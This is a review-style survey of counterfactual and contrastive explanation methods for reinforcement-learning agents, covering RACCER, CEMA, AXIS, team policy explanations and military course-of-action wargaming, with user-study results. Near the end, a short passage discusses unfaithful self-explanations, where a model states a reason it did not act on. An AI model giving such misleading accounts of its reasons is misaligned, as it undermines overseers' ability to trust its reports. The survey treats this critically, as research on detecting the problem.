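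In one Space Invaders example, removing a single enemy changed the agent's action from "move left and shoot" to "move right". But the search for such changes works on an internal encoding of the image rather than the image itself, so the resulting image can contain mistakes. In the submarine game Seaquest, one image showed two submarines, although the game has only one. Small objects such as bullets sometimes disappeared.

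Olson and colleagues asked 30 people to rate how realistic Space Invaders images looked, from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real screens averaged 4.97, generated ones 4.00, and those from a stripped-down version of the method 1.93. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the real and generated screens, but the gap of almost one point suggests that viewers noticed some of the flaws.

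A second study tested whether the pictures help people find a faulty agent. The researchers trained two Space Invaders agents that scored about equally well, one normal and one that could not see its own ship. Sixty participants watched a video of each agent and said which they thought was faulty. They then studied 20 pairs of original and altered screens with the differences highlighted, saw a summary of their own notes, and answered again. Half the participants saw generated screens, while the others saw the most similar real screen, out of 25 million, on which the agent had acted differently.

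| Altered screens | Found the faulty agent before | Found it after | Named the exact fault after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Most similar real screen | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

The generated screens helped because the ship never moved in the ones for the faulty agent, which suggested that the ship's position didn't affect that agent's choices. The real screens were all plausible, but they often differed from the original in many irrelevant ways, such as extra or missing enemies, so many weren't close enough to be useful.

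The size of the benefit is less certain. Olson and colleagues used a stronger setting for the faulty agent than for most other agents, to make the changes in its generated screens easier to see. They had planted the fault themselves, whereas a reviewer looking for an unknown fault wouldn't know which setting would reveal it.

### Searching for situations the agent could reach

Gajcin's method, RACCER, avoids impossible pictures by looking only at states that the agent can reach in a simulator. Its original version builds a tree of possible futures. It starts from the recorded state, tries every action, and scores the resulting states. It then extends the most promising branches, while occasionally trying neglected ones. After 300 rounds, it discards every state in which the policy doesn't choose the alternative action $a'$ and returns the remaining state with the lowest loss:

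$$L = \alpha\, TD + \beta\,(1 - F) + \gamma\,(1 - St).$$

$TD$ is the number of actions needed to reach the state, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $F$ is the average probability that the policy would take those actions, and $St$ is the proportion of simulations in which they lead to the alternative decision. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much each part matters.

For example, suppose the search allows up to five actions. One candidate state is a single action away, but the alternative decision follows in only 10 percent of simulations. Another is two actions away, and the alternative decision follows in 90 percent. If $F$ is 0.5 for both and all the weights are 1, their losses are $0.2 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.6$ and $0.4 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.0$. RACCER therefore ranks the second state higher, even though it is further away.

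Two later versions replace the tree with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of action sequences and keeps the best ones. They can return several answers with different strengths, so nobody has to choose the weights in advance. RACCER-Advance searches forwards from the decision, while RACCER-Rewind goes back a few steps and looks for a different past that would have led to another decision.

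Both versions estimate their scores from simulations with new random events. RACCER-Rewind therefore finds situations that could have arisen from an earlier state, but it doesn't infer the noise of the recorded episode. By Pearl's definition, its answers are interventional rather than counterfactual.

Gajcin compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, a method that Tobias Huber and colleagues introduced in 2023. GANterfactual-RL trains a generator to translate states in which the agent takes one action into states in which it takes another. In a grid game where the agent must clear trees and walls from its path, only 32 percent of the generated states were valid under the game's rules. In that game and another small one, Gajcin found actions leading to the generated states in fewer than 5 percent of cases. RACCER's states were always valid because they came from the simulator.

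Plausibility was harder to achieve. In four test tasks, no version of RACCER had an average $F$ above 0.32. The agent already follows its policy, so unless chance events lead to a different situation, reaching it usually means taking actions the policy wouldn't favour. The agent may therefore not often visit a state, even if it can reach it.

Gajcin recruited 153 people for a user study, and 121 passed the attention checks. Participants saw decisions by two agents in the grid game, along with states in which each agent would have acted differently. The tree-search version of RACCER generated these states for one group, and GANterfactual-RL generated them for the other. Participants then predicted the agents' actions in new states without explanations.

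The RACCER group predicted 76.2 percent of the actions correctly, compared with 70.9 percent for the other group. The difference was statistically significant but small, about one more correct answer in twenty. RACCER's users also rated its explanations as more useful, detailed and complete, but not as more trustworthy. These users were no better than the other group at telling which agent put speed first and which put cost first, and about half the answers were right in both groups.

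The study had no group without explanations, so it shows that RACCER's explanations were better than the alternative but not how much either helped. In the Space Invaders study, by contrast, everyone first answered without explanations.

### "Even if" explanations

A semifactual explanation describes a change that would not have altered the decision. For example, robot 1 would have waited for the loaded robot 2 even if the two had been 6 metres apart. This shows that a small error in the distance sensor could not have reversed the decision to wait.

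A good semifactual differs from the recorded situation in a way that makes the decision more surprising. "Even if robot 2 had been 2 metres away" would be useless, because robot 1 has more reason to wait at that distance. Gajcin adapted her search to look for reachable situations that result from unexpected events but leave the action unchanged.

She tested the semifactuals on 90 people in three groups. The group that saw semifactuals from her forward search predicted 77.6 percent of the agent's actions correctly, compared with 75.0 percent for her backward search and 68.6 percent for S-GEN, a method designed for ordinary classifiers. Neither these differences nor those in how participants rated the explanations were significant.

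This is weak evidence that the search method makes no difference. The largest gap, 9 percentage points, was bigger than the one that reached significance in the counterfactual study, but each group had only about 30 people. The study also had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show whether semifactuals help at all.

### How do current methods compare?

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) tested four methods on a larger problem, a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme. One trained policy moves bikes between five stations. At each step, it chooses where to take bikes from, where to send them and how many to move, up to ten. The state has 38 features, such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station.

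The researchers chose 100 states in which the choice of action mattered a lot, and asked each method for a state in which the policy would have acted differently:

| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER, tree search | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found an answer | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Time per answer | under 1 millisecond | 191 seconds | 35 seconds | 71 seconds |
| Features changed | 69% | 31% | 57% | 59% |
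| Plausible answers | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GANterfactual-RL needed more than half a day of training before it could produce an answer, whereas RACCER needed no training. An answer counted as plausible if it satisfied three basic rules, such as that a station can't have more bikes than it can hold.

The high success rate is less impressive because any different action counted, even sending nine bikes instead of ten to the same station. A reviewer usually wants to know what change would lead to a particular alternative, such as sending the bikes somewhere else, and that is harder to find.

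The answers also involve many changes. Even the tree search altered about 12 of the 38 features on average, and GANterfactual-RL altered about 26. When a simulator moves forward a few steps, the weather and many other features may change together, whether or not they affect the decision. Gajcin and colleagues didn't test the explanations on people, so it is unclear whether anyone could pick out the important changes.

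### Editing the input and changing the world

Setting $c$ to 0 makes robot 1 go. This doesn't show that robot 1 would have gone if robot 2 had been unloaded, because without a load, robot 2 might have driven faster and been much closer to the crossing by then.

Suppose robot 2 set off from a point $S$ metres away, 3 seconds before the decision. It drives at 2 metres per second when loaded and 3 when unloaded, so its speed and its distance from robot 1 are

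$$V = 3 - c, \qquad d = S - 3V.$$

The starting distance $S$ is the noise term. Robot 2 was loaded and 4 metres away, so the reviewer can infer that $S$ was 10. If robot 2 had set off from the same place without a load, it would have been $10 - 9 = 1$ metre away when robot 1 made its decision. Robot 1's score would have been $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, and robot 1 would still have waited.

The table compares this with other changes:

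| Change | $d$ | $c$ | Score | Robot 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | −1 | Waits |
| Edit the load input only | 4 | 0 | +1 | Goes |
| Unload robot 2 before it sets off | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | Waits |
| Unload robot 2 but limit its speed to 2 | 4 | 0 | +1 | Goes |
| Delay robot 2 by 1.5 seconds | 7 | 1 | +0.5 | Goes |

Editing the input shows how the policy responds to what it observes. The edit intervenes on robot 1's observation, not on robot 2's load, so it correctly predicts what would have happened if a faulty sensor had failed to detect the load. To predict the effect of actually unloading robot 2, the reviewer also needs the equations that connect load, speed and distance.

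A reviewer who confuses the two might give all the robots lighter loads so that robot 1 waits less often. That wouldn't help in this example, although the edited input suggests it would.

RACCER partly avoids this mistake. If unloaded robots drive faster in its simulator, it will never propose a state in which an unloaded robot has driven at the loaded speed. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the load, because it searches for any reachable state in which the decision is different.

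If the policy is partly random, the answer also depends on the noise behind the agent's choice. Suppose robot 1 goes with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\text{score}})$, which was 0.27 in the recorded situation, where it waited. If the noise is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the robot goes when the noise is below this probability, the noise must have been above 0.27. Editing the load input raises the probability to 0.73. With the same noise, robot 1 would then have gone with probability $(0.73 - 0.27)/(1 - 0.27)$, or about 0.63. If robot 2 had really been unloaded, the probability of going would have been 0.38, and the same calculation gives about 0.15.

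### When the situation includes other agents

Robot 2 might be 7 metres away because it set off late, or because it detected an obstacle at the crossing and turned back. As with the robot stuck on the bridge, the edited input is the same in both cases but the result differs, because in the second case robot 1 drives into the obstacle.

A counterfactual that changes another agent's position is plausible only if that agent's policy could have put it there. The 1.5-second delay is ordinary if robot 2 pauses before one trip in five, but if robot 2 never sets off late, the delay would require a breakdown or an outside instruction. The reviewer therefore has to check the change against robot 2's policy as well as robot 1's.

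Messages need similar care, because changing a report is different from changing the fact it describes. Suppose robot 2 reports its load by radio and robot 1 has no other way to check it. Changing only the report represents a false message or a transmission error. Robot 1 would then go while a loaded robot 2 was only 4 metres away. This test is useful because it shows that a single wrong message can change robot 1's decision. To find out what would have happened if robot 2 had really been unloaded, the reviewer changes the load and lets the message, speed and distance follow from it.

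Robot 1 doesn't observe robot 2's policy, so the policy can affect robot 1's decision only through $d$ and $c$. If robot 2's policy had been to drive at 1 metre per second when loaded, robot 2 would have been 7 metres away and robot 1 would have gone. The reviewer can describe this as a change in either robot 2's policy or the distance, but the policy is the only one of the two that an engineer could alter.

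Robot 1 could also have learned a different policy if it had trained with a different partner. If robot 2 had always given way, robot 1 might have learned to ignore its load and go whenever $0.5d - 1$ was positive. With that policy, it would have gone in the recorded situation. This example changes robot 1's policy rather than the situation, so it isn't a counterfactual state. The engineers would have to retrain robot 1 to find out what it would have learned.

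### From one agent to a team

In their experiments, Olson and colleagues, Gajcin, and Gajcin and colleagues explain one policy at a time. In Gajcin's motorway task, the other vehicles are part of the environment's randomness. The bike-sharing scheme has five stations but only one decision-maker. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and describes counterfactual explanations as under-represented even in this wider field.

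Testing a network on edited inputs works just as well when the agent belongs to a team, because each agent acts on its own information and the reviewer can examine its policy without running the others. But an edit has to be consistent with the agent's memory. If robot 1 observed robot 2 at 5 metres a moment ago, a jump to 7 metres may produce an input unlike anything in its training. The Atari agents had a similar problem on a smaller scale, because they took the last four screens as input and the generator produced only one.

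RACCER's search needs a larger change. It tries only the actions of the agent whose decision it explains, and robot 1 can back away from robot 2 but can't remove robot 2's load. If other agents' choices count only as chance events, the search treats a deliberate decision by robot 2 the same way as a gust of wind. It also matters which robot takes an unlikely action, because robot 1 doing so lowers $F$, while robot 2 doing so lowers $St$.

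Including the other agents' actions in the search makes it much larger. One agent with six actions has 7,776 possible sequences of five actions, while two such agents have about 60 million joint sequences. The reviewer can shrink the search by changing one robot's decision at one step and letting both policies determine everything else. With two robots, five steps and five alternatives to each recorded action, this leaves 50 changes to try. However, it will miss situations that arise only when both robots depart from their usual behaviour.

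## How can "why this and not that?" be answered for interacting agents?

In the warehouse example, robot 1 waited at the crossing because robot 2 was loaded and only 4 metres away. This is a good answer for someone who expected robot 1 to go first, but it is less useful to someone who expected robot 1 to take another aisle, or to someone who expected robot 2 to wait. All three might ask "Why did robot 1 wait?" with a different alternative in mind.

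A contrastive question asks why an agent took one action, called the fact, rather than another, called the foil. People often leave the foil unstated. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites Hilton's observation that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". Tim Miller, who studies how people explain things, distinguishes these questions from questions about two events that both happened, as *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes. For example, a reviewer can begin to answer "Why did robot 1 wait today but go yesterday?" by comparing the records from the two days.

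A contrastive question can have two kinds of answer. If someone asks why a car stopped for pedestrians instead of driving on, one answer is that it would have kept going if nobody had been in the road, which describes a counterfactual state. The other, from *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), is that it would have run over the pedestrians if it had not stopped, which gives the purpose of stopping.

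Naming the foil, the "that" in "why this and not that?", shortens the answer because the explanation only has to cover the difference between the foil and what the agent did. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, confirmed this for programs that have explicit beliefs, goals and plans. He also found some evidence that people preferred contrastive answers. But he found no clear benefit from giving an explanation over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none.

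### From action to reward

A trained network has no explicit plans to read out, so *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) explains the network's actions with a separate causal model of the environment, called an action influence model. This model is a causal graph in which each arrow is labelled with an action. A variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it.

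The main example is StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. The agent has four actions, and the graph has nine variables. When the agent builds a supply depot, for instance, the new number of depots depends on the number of workers. The number of army units depends on the number of depots and barracks, but only when the agent trains units. The arrows end at the rewards, which the agent earns by destroying enemy units and buildings.

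The researchers draw the graph by hand. While the agent trains, a regression fits each equation to the recorded steps in which the agent took the corresponding action.

To answer "why did the agent build a supply depot?", the method follows the arrows from the action to the rewards. More depots allow more army units, which destroy more of the enemy. If the chain is long, the explanation keeps only the first and last links.

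Answering "why not barracks?" takes four steps:

1. Follow the chain from the action taken: depots, army units, destroyed units and buildings.
2. Follow the chain from the rejected action: barracks, army units, destroyed units and buildings.
3. Use the equations to estimate the values at which the agent would have chosen barracks. In the example, this requires three depots, and the agent had one.
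4. Keep the variables that differ between the two cases, and add the goal.

The resulting explanation is that building a supply depot is more desirable, to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. Both chains lead to that goal, so the goal doesn't explain the preference. The comparison of one depot with three is the informative part, but the explanation reduces it to "more".

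The method sets every variable to its current value, so the noise terms play no part. A more serious limitation is that the equations describe the game, not the agent's network. An agent that built depots at fixed intervals, whatever the state of the game, could get the same explanation. Madumal and colleagues tested for this kind of mismatch by using the equations to predict the agent's next action. The predictions were right 95 percent of the time in StarCraft II, but only 57 to 86 percent in five other tasks, even with the best of three regression methods for each.

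They also tested the explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. Participants watched clips of the game, asked why and why-not questions, and then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, so someone who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8 out of 16.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
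| Causal chain | 10.90 |
| Causal chain with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| List of relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The simple causal chain did significantly better than the list of variables (p = 0.034) and no explanation (p = 0.006). The gain over no explanation was about one more correct prediction in eight. The more detailed version did not do significantly better than either. Participants rated the simple chains as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the lists, but the effect on trust was not significant.

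Drawing the graph by hand gets harder as the number of variables grows. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Mueller and Papenhausen instead infer it from recorded play of MicroRTS, another strategy game. They estimate each feature's effect on every other feature, adjusting for the rest, and can build a separate graph for a particular state. A user can then ask how more barracks on one side would change the number of heavy units on the other. However, hidden common causes can produce false arrows in the graph.

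### Simulating the traffic

In both strategy games, the causal graph represents the opponent only through variables such as its number of units, but a driver's reasons in traffic usually involve what particular other drivers are doing. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for such cases called CEMA. It needs no causal graph, only a model that can simulate how all the agents might continue from a given state.

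CEMA builds on a psychological theory by Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas. According to this theory, people imagine several alternatives close to what happened, then pick as causes the factors that go together with the outcome across those alternatives. CEMA imitates this in four steps:

1. Roll the episode back to a moment before the action that the user asked about.
2. Simulate many possible futures from there, in which every agent, including the one under review, chooses again.
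3. Mark each future with $y = 1$ if the action occurs again and $y = 0$ if it doesn't.
4. Measure what distinguishes the two sets of futures.

The last step produces two kinds of explanation. A goal-based explanation, which the researchers call teleological, compares the agent's rewards. For each component $r_j$, such as journey time or the presence of a collision, CEMA calculates

$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}[r_j \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[r_j \mid y=0]$$

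and ranks the components by the size of the difference.

A mechanistic explanation looks for the influence of other agents. CEMA describes each future with yes-or-no features, such as whether another vehicle brakes, stops or turns. It then fits a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the action occurs:

$$P(y=1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i)}}.$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't. A feature with a large positive weight $w_i$ tends to occur with the action, so CEMA ranks it highly as a cause.

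### Why did the car change lanes?

In one scene, a self-driving car approaches a junction and plans to drive straight on. Another vehicle, vehicle 1, cuts in front of it and slows down to turn right. The car moves to the left lane, and a passenger asks why.

Suppose CEMA simulates 100 futures. Vehicle 1 brakes in 70 of them, and the car changes lanes in 56 of those. In the 30 where vehicle 1 doesn't brake, the car changes lanes in only 4. The odds of a lane change are 56 to 14 when vehicle 1 brakes and 4 to 26 when it doesn't, so braking makes the odds 26 times higher. If braking is the only feature, its weight in the regression is $\ln 26$, or about 3.3.

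For the actual scene, CEMA's answer was that the lane change would reduce the time to the goal. Its answer to a follow-up "why?" was that vehicle 1 would be slower because it would decelerate and turn right. Another answer was that the car would have gone straight on if vehicle 1 hadn't changed lanes earlier.

CEMA divides the simulated futures into the periods before and after the lane change starts. An average over the whole episode could hide that vehicle 1 was at first faster than the car and later slower.

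The division creates a problem for the feature "slower than the car". If the car stays behind vehicle 1, it has to slow down to the same speed. If it changes lanes, it can keep its speed, and vehicle 1 is then slower than the car. The feature may therefore predict the lane change partly because the lane change causes it. Vehicle 1's braking is a safer explanation, as long as vehicle 1 isn't reacting to the lane change.

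To answer a contrastive question such as "Why aren't you going straight?", CEMA compares futures in which the agent goes straight (the foil) with futures in which it takes its actual action (the fact). In this example, its explanation was that going straight would take longer.

### A counterfactual or a new simulation?

CEMA starts from a recorded state but draws new random events after that, so it doesn't meet Pearl's requirement of shared noise, which *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) emphasises. It also lets the car choose whether to change lanes, rather than forcing the choice, and then sorts the resulting futures by what the car did. The comparison is therefore closer to "seeing" than to "intervening", even though it takes place inside a simulator.

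The sorting can distort the goal-based explanation. Suppose vehicle 1 brakes in half of 100 futures, and the car usually changes lanes when it does:

| Vehicle 1 | Futures with lane change | Journey time | Futures without | Journey time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 45 | 22 seconds | 5 | 30 seconds |
| Keeps its speed | 5 | 20 seconds | 45 | 20 seconds |
| Average | | 21.8 seconds | | 21.0 seconds |

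Changing lanes saves 8 seconds when vehicle 1 brakes and makes no difference otherwise. But the average journey is longer in the futures where the car changes lanes, because it mostly does so when there is a slow vehicle ahead. CEMA's formula would therefore be wrong here. Forcing both actions in every future would give the correct average saving of 4 seconds.

Gyevnar and colleagues reduce this risk by starting the goal-based simulations just before the action, which leaves little time for new events to influence the choice. For mechanistic explanations, they start earlier, at the beginning of the car's previous action, to see how the choice varies with the behaviour of other vehicles.

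New random events are appropriate when a passenger wants to know why the car changed lanes. The car chose without knowing exactly what would happen next, so its reasons can't depend on random events that came later. An investigator of a particular crash would need an exact replay instead.

### How reliable are CEMA's explanations?

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA in four driving scenes, and its explanations agreed with those of experts. In one scene, the car merged early because another vehicle had stopped to let it in. CEMA ranked this stop as the main cause. It also identified that the queue ahead was stationary, so the other vehicle had no reason to move up.

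The researchers then added vehicles that had no influence on the car. With 20 vehicles in the lane-change scene, CEMA still ranked the original causes highest among 180 features. The rankings also changed little when the researchers varied the number of simulated futures between 5 and 100.

Their other test made the predictions of what the other vehicles would do less accurate. If a vehicle has $d$ possible courses with probabilities $\theta_i$, they replace these with

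$$\phi_i = \frac{\theta_i + \alpha}{1 + d\alpha}.$$

The usual setting of $\alpha = 0.1$ changes probabilities of 0.98, 0.02 and 0 to 0.83, 0.09 and 0.08, so even the course that the model had ruled out occurs in some futures. At the highest setting, 31.62, all three are close to one third. The causal weights stayed roughly the same across this range. This is reassuring but not very surprising, because the regression measures how the car's choice varies with another vehicle's braking, and that relationship need not change when braking becomes more common. The test doesn't cover errors in the model of the car's own decisions.

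For the human evaluation, 54 people watched videos of the scenes and explained the car's behaviour. The researchers selected 25 of the best explanations for each scene and mixed them with five from CEMA. Another 200 people rated random selections from 1 to 5. For about half of them, the researchers printed CEMA's explanations in bold and told them that these came from the car. The fitted averages for people with no experience of automated driving were:

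| | CEMA | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| CEMA's explanations marked | 3.31 | 3.15 |
| Nothing marked | 3.09 | 3.10 |

Overall, the difference between CEMA and the human explanations was not significant (p = 0.21). When the explanations were not marked, their fitted averages were almost equal. The paper reports a significant advantage for CEMA in this condition, but the coefficient it cites measures how much CEMA's own ratings fell without the marking. CEMA therefore matched good explanations by non-experts, and people rated its explanations slightly higher when they knew the car had produced them.

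Participants who were asked about trust after seeing the explanations rated their trust in self-driving cars 0.11 points higher out of 5 than those who were asked beforehand. The difference was statistically significant but small. The study didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone predict what the car would do, so it can't show whether the extra trust was justified.

### Questions about a decentralised team

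CEMA explains the decisions of one agent among others. The operator of a rescue team may instead want to know when two robots will help each other, or why they haven't. These questions are hard to answer when each robot observes only its own surroundings and no shared clock records the order of events.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) combines the robots' individual lists of completed tasks into a Hasse diagram, a graph whose arrows show which tasks must have come before which. For example, suppose robot 2 removed an obstacle and then rescued a victim with robot 4, while robot 3 put out a fire. Robot 2's list puts the obstacle before the rescue, but no list shows whether the fire was put out before or after the rescue.

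The method answers three types of question by comparing diagrams from many simulated episodes:

- "When do robots 2 and 4 rescue the victim?" The method describes each point in the diagrams by yes-or-no conditions, then finds the shortest logical formula that separates the points where the rescue happens from the others. The answer might be that someone must have removed the obstacle and that the fire may need to be out.
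- "Why don't they rescue the victim when only the obstacle is gone?" The method compares the user's situation with successful rescues and reports what is missing. Here the answer would be that the fire may need to be out.
- "What do the robots do after the rescue?" The method lists the tasks that come next and those that may come next.

"May" here means that the records don't establish the order. The fire might have nothing to do with the rescue. "Must" describes only what happened in the simulated episodes. If the robots always clear the obstacle first but could have driven around it, the explanation would still list clearing it as a requirement. To find out whether the fire matters, the operator could run a simulation in which robot 3 can't put it out and see whether the rescue still happens.

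The approach extends *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which answered similar questions for teams with central control. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) notes that those answers describe likely paths rather than a single run. The new "when" and "why not" answers also describe likely paths, so they are more useful to an operator who wants to know how a team usually behaves than to someone investigating a single failure.

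Boggess and colleagues compared their method with one that analyses each robot separately and merges the results. In a rescue task with nine robots, their method's "when" explanations contained 9 certain and 2 possible conditions, while the other method's contained 54 conditions. But in a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, their method's explanations contained no certain conditions and 153 possible ones, which is too many to use.

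In a study with 21 people, participants correctly answered significantly more questions of all three types with the new explanations than with the other ones. They also rated the new explanations higher on all seven measures, including understanding and trust. The effects were very large, but the test favoured the new method because some questions were about which tasks could happen next, and the other explanations listed only tasks that were certain to happen. The study shows that people can use information about uncertainty when given it, but not how much either method helps compared with no explanation.

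Another 20 people answered questions about summaries of the team's behaviour. On average, they got 4.25 out of 6 right with the Hasse diagrams, shown as a table and a list of rules, and 3.10 with separate graphs for each robot.

### Language models as explainers

The CEMA researchers coded every question by hand and used a fixed program to write the answers. A language model can take questions in ordinary words, but it then has to infer the foil. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) reports finding no earlier research on how well the foils that language models infer from such questions match those that people infer.

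One can also ask a language model to explain an action without a simulator. Gyevnar and colleagues described their four driving scenes to GPT-3.5. After repeated prompting, it identified the causes in two scenes but not in the other two, even with many hints.

Newer systems connect a language model to tools that can test an explanation. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses five language-model agents to match a user's question to an explanation method or write code for an alternative policy. Kim, Chen and colleagues tested it on a single controller for a system of four tanks.

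*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, which works with several agents. A language model receives a description of the episode and the user's question, then queries a driving simulator. Its queries can remove a vehicle, add one, force a vehicle to take a certain action, or look up what a vehicle was doing. The model revises its explanation after each simulation, for up to ten rounds.

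Unlike CEMA, AXIS intervenes on the agents directly, but neither method infers the recorded noise. In the lane-change scene, according to one model's output, the car stayed in its lane both when vehicle 1 didn't cut in and when vehicle 1 was absent.

The researchers tested AXIS on ten scenes with up to five vehicles. Another language model, Claude 3.5, scored the explanations from 1 to 5 for agreement with an expert's explanation. It also used them to predict what the car would do next, choosing from four options:

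| Model | Correctness alone | Correctness with AXIS | Next action alone | Next action with AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 59% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 | 3.18 | 59% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 | 3.59 | 27% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 | 4.23 | 59% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 | 4.00 | 59% | 50% |

Correctness rose for all five models. Predictions of the car's goal improved for four models, but predictions of its next action improved for only two and got worse for three. Without an explanation, Claude 3.5 predicted 53 percent of the actions correctly.

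The gains in correctness are also less certain than they look. For each question, the researchers used the AXIS explanation from the round Claude 3.5 scored highest for correctness and user preference, whereas each model alone gave only one explanation. The standard errors are about 0.3 points, which is about the size of several of the gains. No people rated the explanations, and Claude 3.5 sometimes marked them down for leaving out exact times and distances, details a passenger might not want.

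A convincing explanation may still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't give the real reasons for the agent's action. With AXIS, this can happen if the language model misreports a simulation or the simulator misrepresents the agents. A reviewer can check for misreporting by comparing each claim with the simulation log. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) takes a similar approach, extracting rules from a written explanation and testing them for correctness.

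An explanation is harder to check when the agent is a language model explaining its own action. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers with and without its explanations. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent.

Training a model to state the correct reason for a decision doesn't ensure that it acted on that reason. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model to state a reason for intervening, classified into one of five categories. Training raised the agreement between the stated and correct categories from 0.378 to as much as 0.474. The paper cautions that this is not evidence of more faithful reasoning, because a model can simply learn which reason is expected. A reviewer can test a stated reason by removing the circumstance it cites. If an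 agent claims to have waited because another agent reported a delay, the reviewer can run it again without that report and see whether it still waits.

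## How are courses of action reviewed in planning and wargames?

Military staffs have two established ways of reviewing decisions. In course-of-action analysis, they compare options before an operation. In an after-action review, the people who took part draw lessons from what happened. Developers now offer tools based on reinforcement learning for both, but only part of this work involves counterfactual questions.

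### Before and after an operation

Course-of-action analysis is the fourth of seven planning steps in the U.S. Army War College's *Campaign Planning Handbook* (2021). By then the staff have developed several options, and they test each one in a wargame before the commander chooses. In Marine Corps University's *1-24a COA Wargaming*, the staff play each option against selected enemy courses of action and possible reactions of the population, looking for weaknesses, risks and shortages. A turn in the Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web* consists of an action, a reaction, a civilian reaction and a counteraction. Staffs often improvise the rules because, according to a U.S. Army article, Army schools teach no standard wargame for this purpose.

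*army seizing chance to learn* (2023) lists the four questions an after-action review covers: what the participants set out to do, what happened, why it happened, and what they will do next time. Army guidelines allot about a quarter of the time to the first two questions together, a quarter to the third, and half to the last. Under the U.S. Army's *army leaders guide to aar* (2013), the leader gathers as many views of the event as possible, including those of the soldiers who played the enemy. The follow-up can include retraining and new standard procedures, according to the U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025).

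Civilians use after-action reviews too, in transport, medicine and emergency response, as Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, note. Suppose an ambulance dispatcher can choose between the motorway and the town road. A crash blocks the motorway on 20 percent of trips, and other drivers then divert to the town road. The table gives the percentage of ambulances that arrive in time:

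| Route | No crash | Crash | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Town road | 80 | 30 | 70 |

Course-of-action analysis compares 80 percent with 70 and favours the motorway. This is an interventional question, since the trip has not happened yet.

Suppose the ambulance takes the motorway, meets a crash and arrives late. The first two review questions compare the plan with the record, which shows that something went wrong but not what would have prevented it. To find out why the ambulance was late, the reviewers may ask whether it would have arrived in time by the town road. This question is counterfactual, so they have to assume that the crash still happened. The ambulance would have had a 30 percent chance of arriving in time by the town road, so it would probably have been late that way too.

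The last question is again about the future. If traffic reports show crashes before the ambulance leaves, the dispatcher can use the town road in those cases, which raises the overall rate from 80 to 86 percent.

### Predicting the opponent's reply

Chance, Pender and colleagues, in *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, presented a planning tool called Red Force Response to NATO. Planners call their own side Blue and the opponent Red. The Blue commander sets up a scenario in a simulator, and Red's units learn to defeat Blue through reinforcement learning.

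In one scenario, Blue sends two groups of tanks and a frigate to capture a stretch of coast. Blue follows a fixed plan and would succeed within an hour if Red did nothing. Red has a frigate and six aircraft. Its units earn rewards for attacking and winning, plus a "curiosity" reward for reaching situations that a neural network failed to predict, which encourages them to try unfamiliar tactics. After training with both kinds of reward, Red won 85 percent of its campaigns.

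In the other scenario, which uses a simpler simulator, Red's aircraft have to stop Blue's armour from capturing two bridges. The trained Red force won 91 percent of the campaigns, compared with 27 percent for a plan that a person had specified. With 200 test campaigns, the standard error of the 91 percent is about 2 percentage points.

Both simulators draw new random events in every campaign. Planning has no real episode whose noise the tool could infer, and it doesn't need one. But in the bridge scenario, Red practised against Blue for 17,587 campaigns, which no real commander gets to do. The tool therefore finds a reply that could do great damage, but a real opponent might not choose it. Chance and colleagues warn that a real Red commander might not accept the risks that the trained units took.

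In the coastal scenario, Blue also never changes its plan, so the simulation covers the action and the reaction but not the counteraction. A 91 percent win rate for Red doesn't show that Blue has chosen a bad plan, because Red might do as well against the alternatives. To compare five Blue plans, the staff would have to train Red against each. Training and testing took about 16 hours for the bridge scenario, so five plans would take about 80 hours on the same machine.

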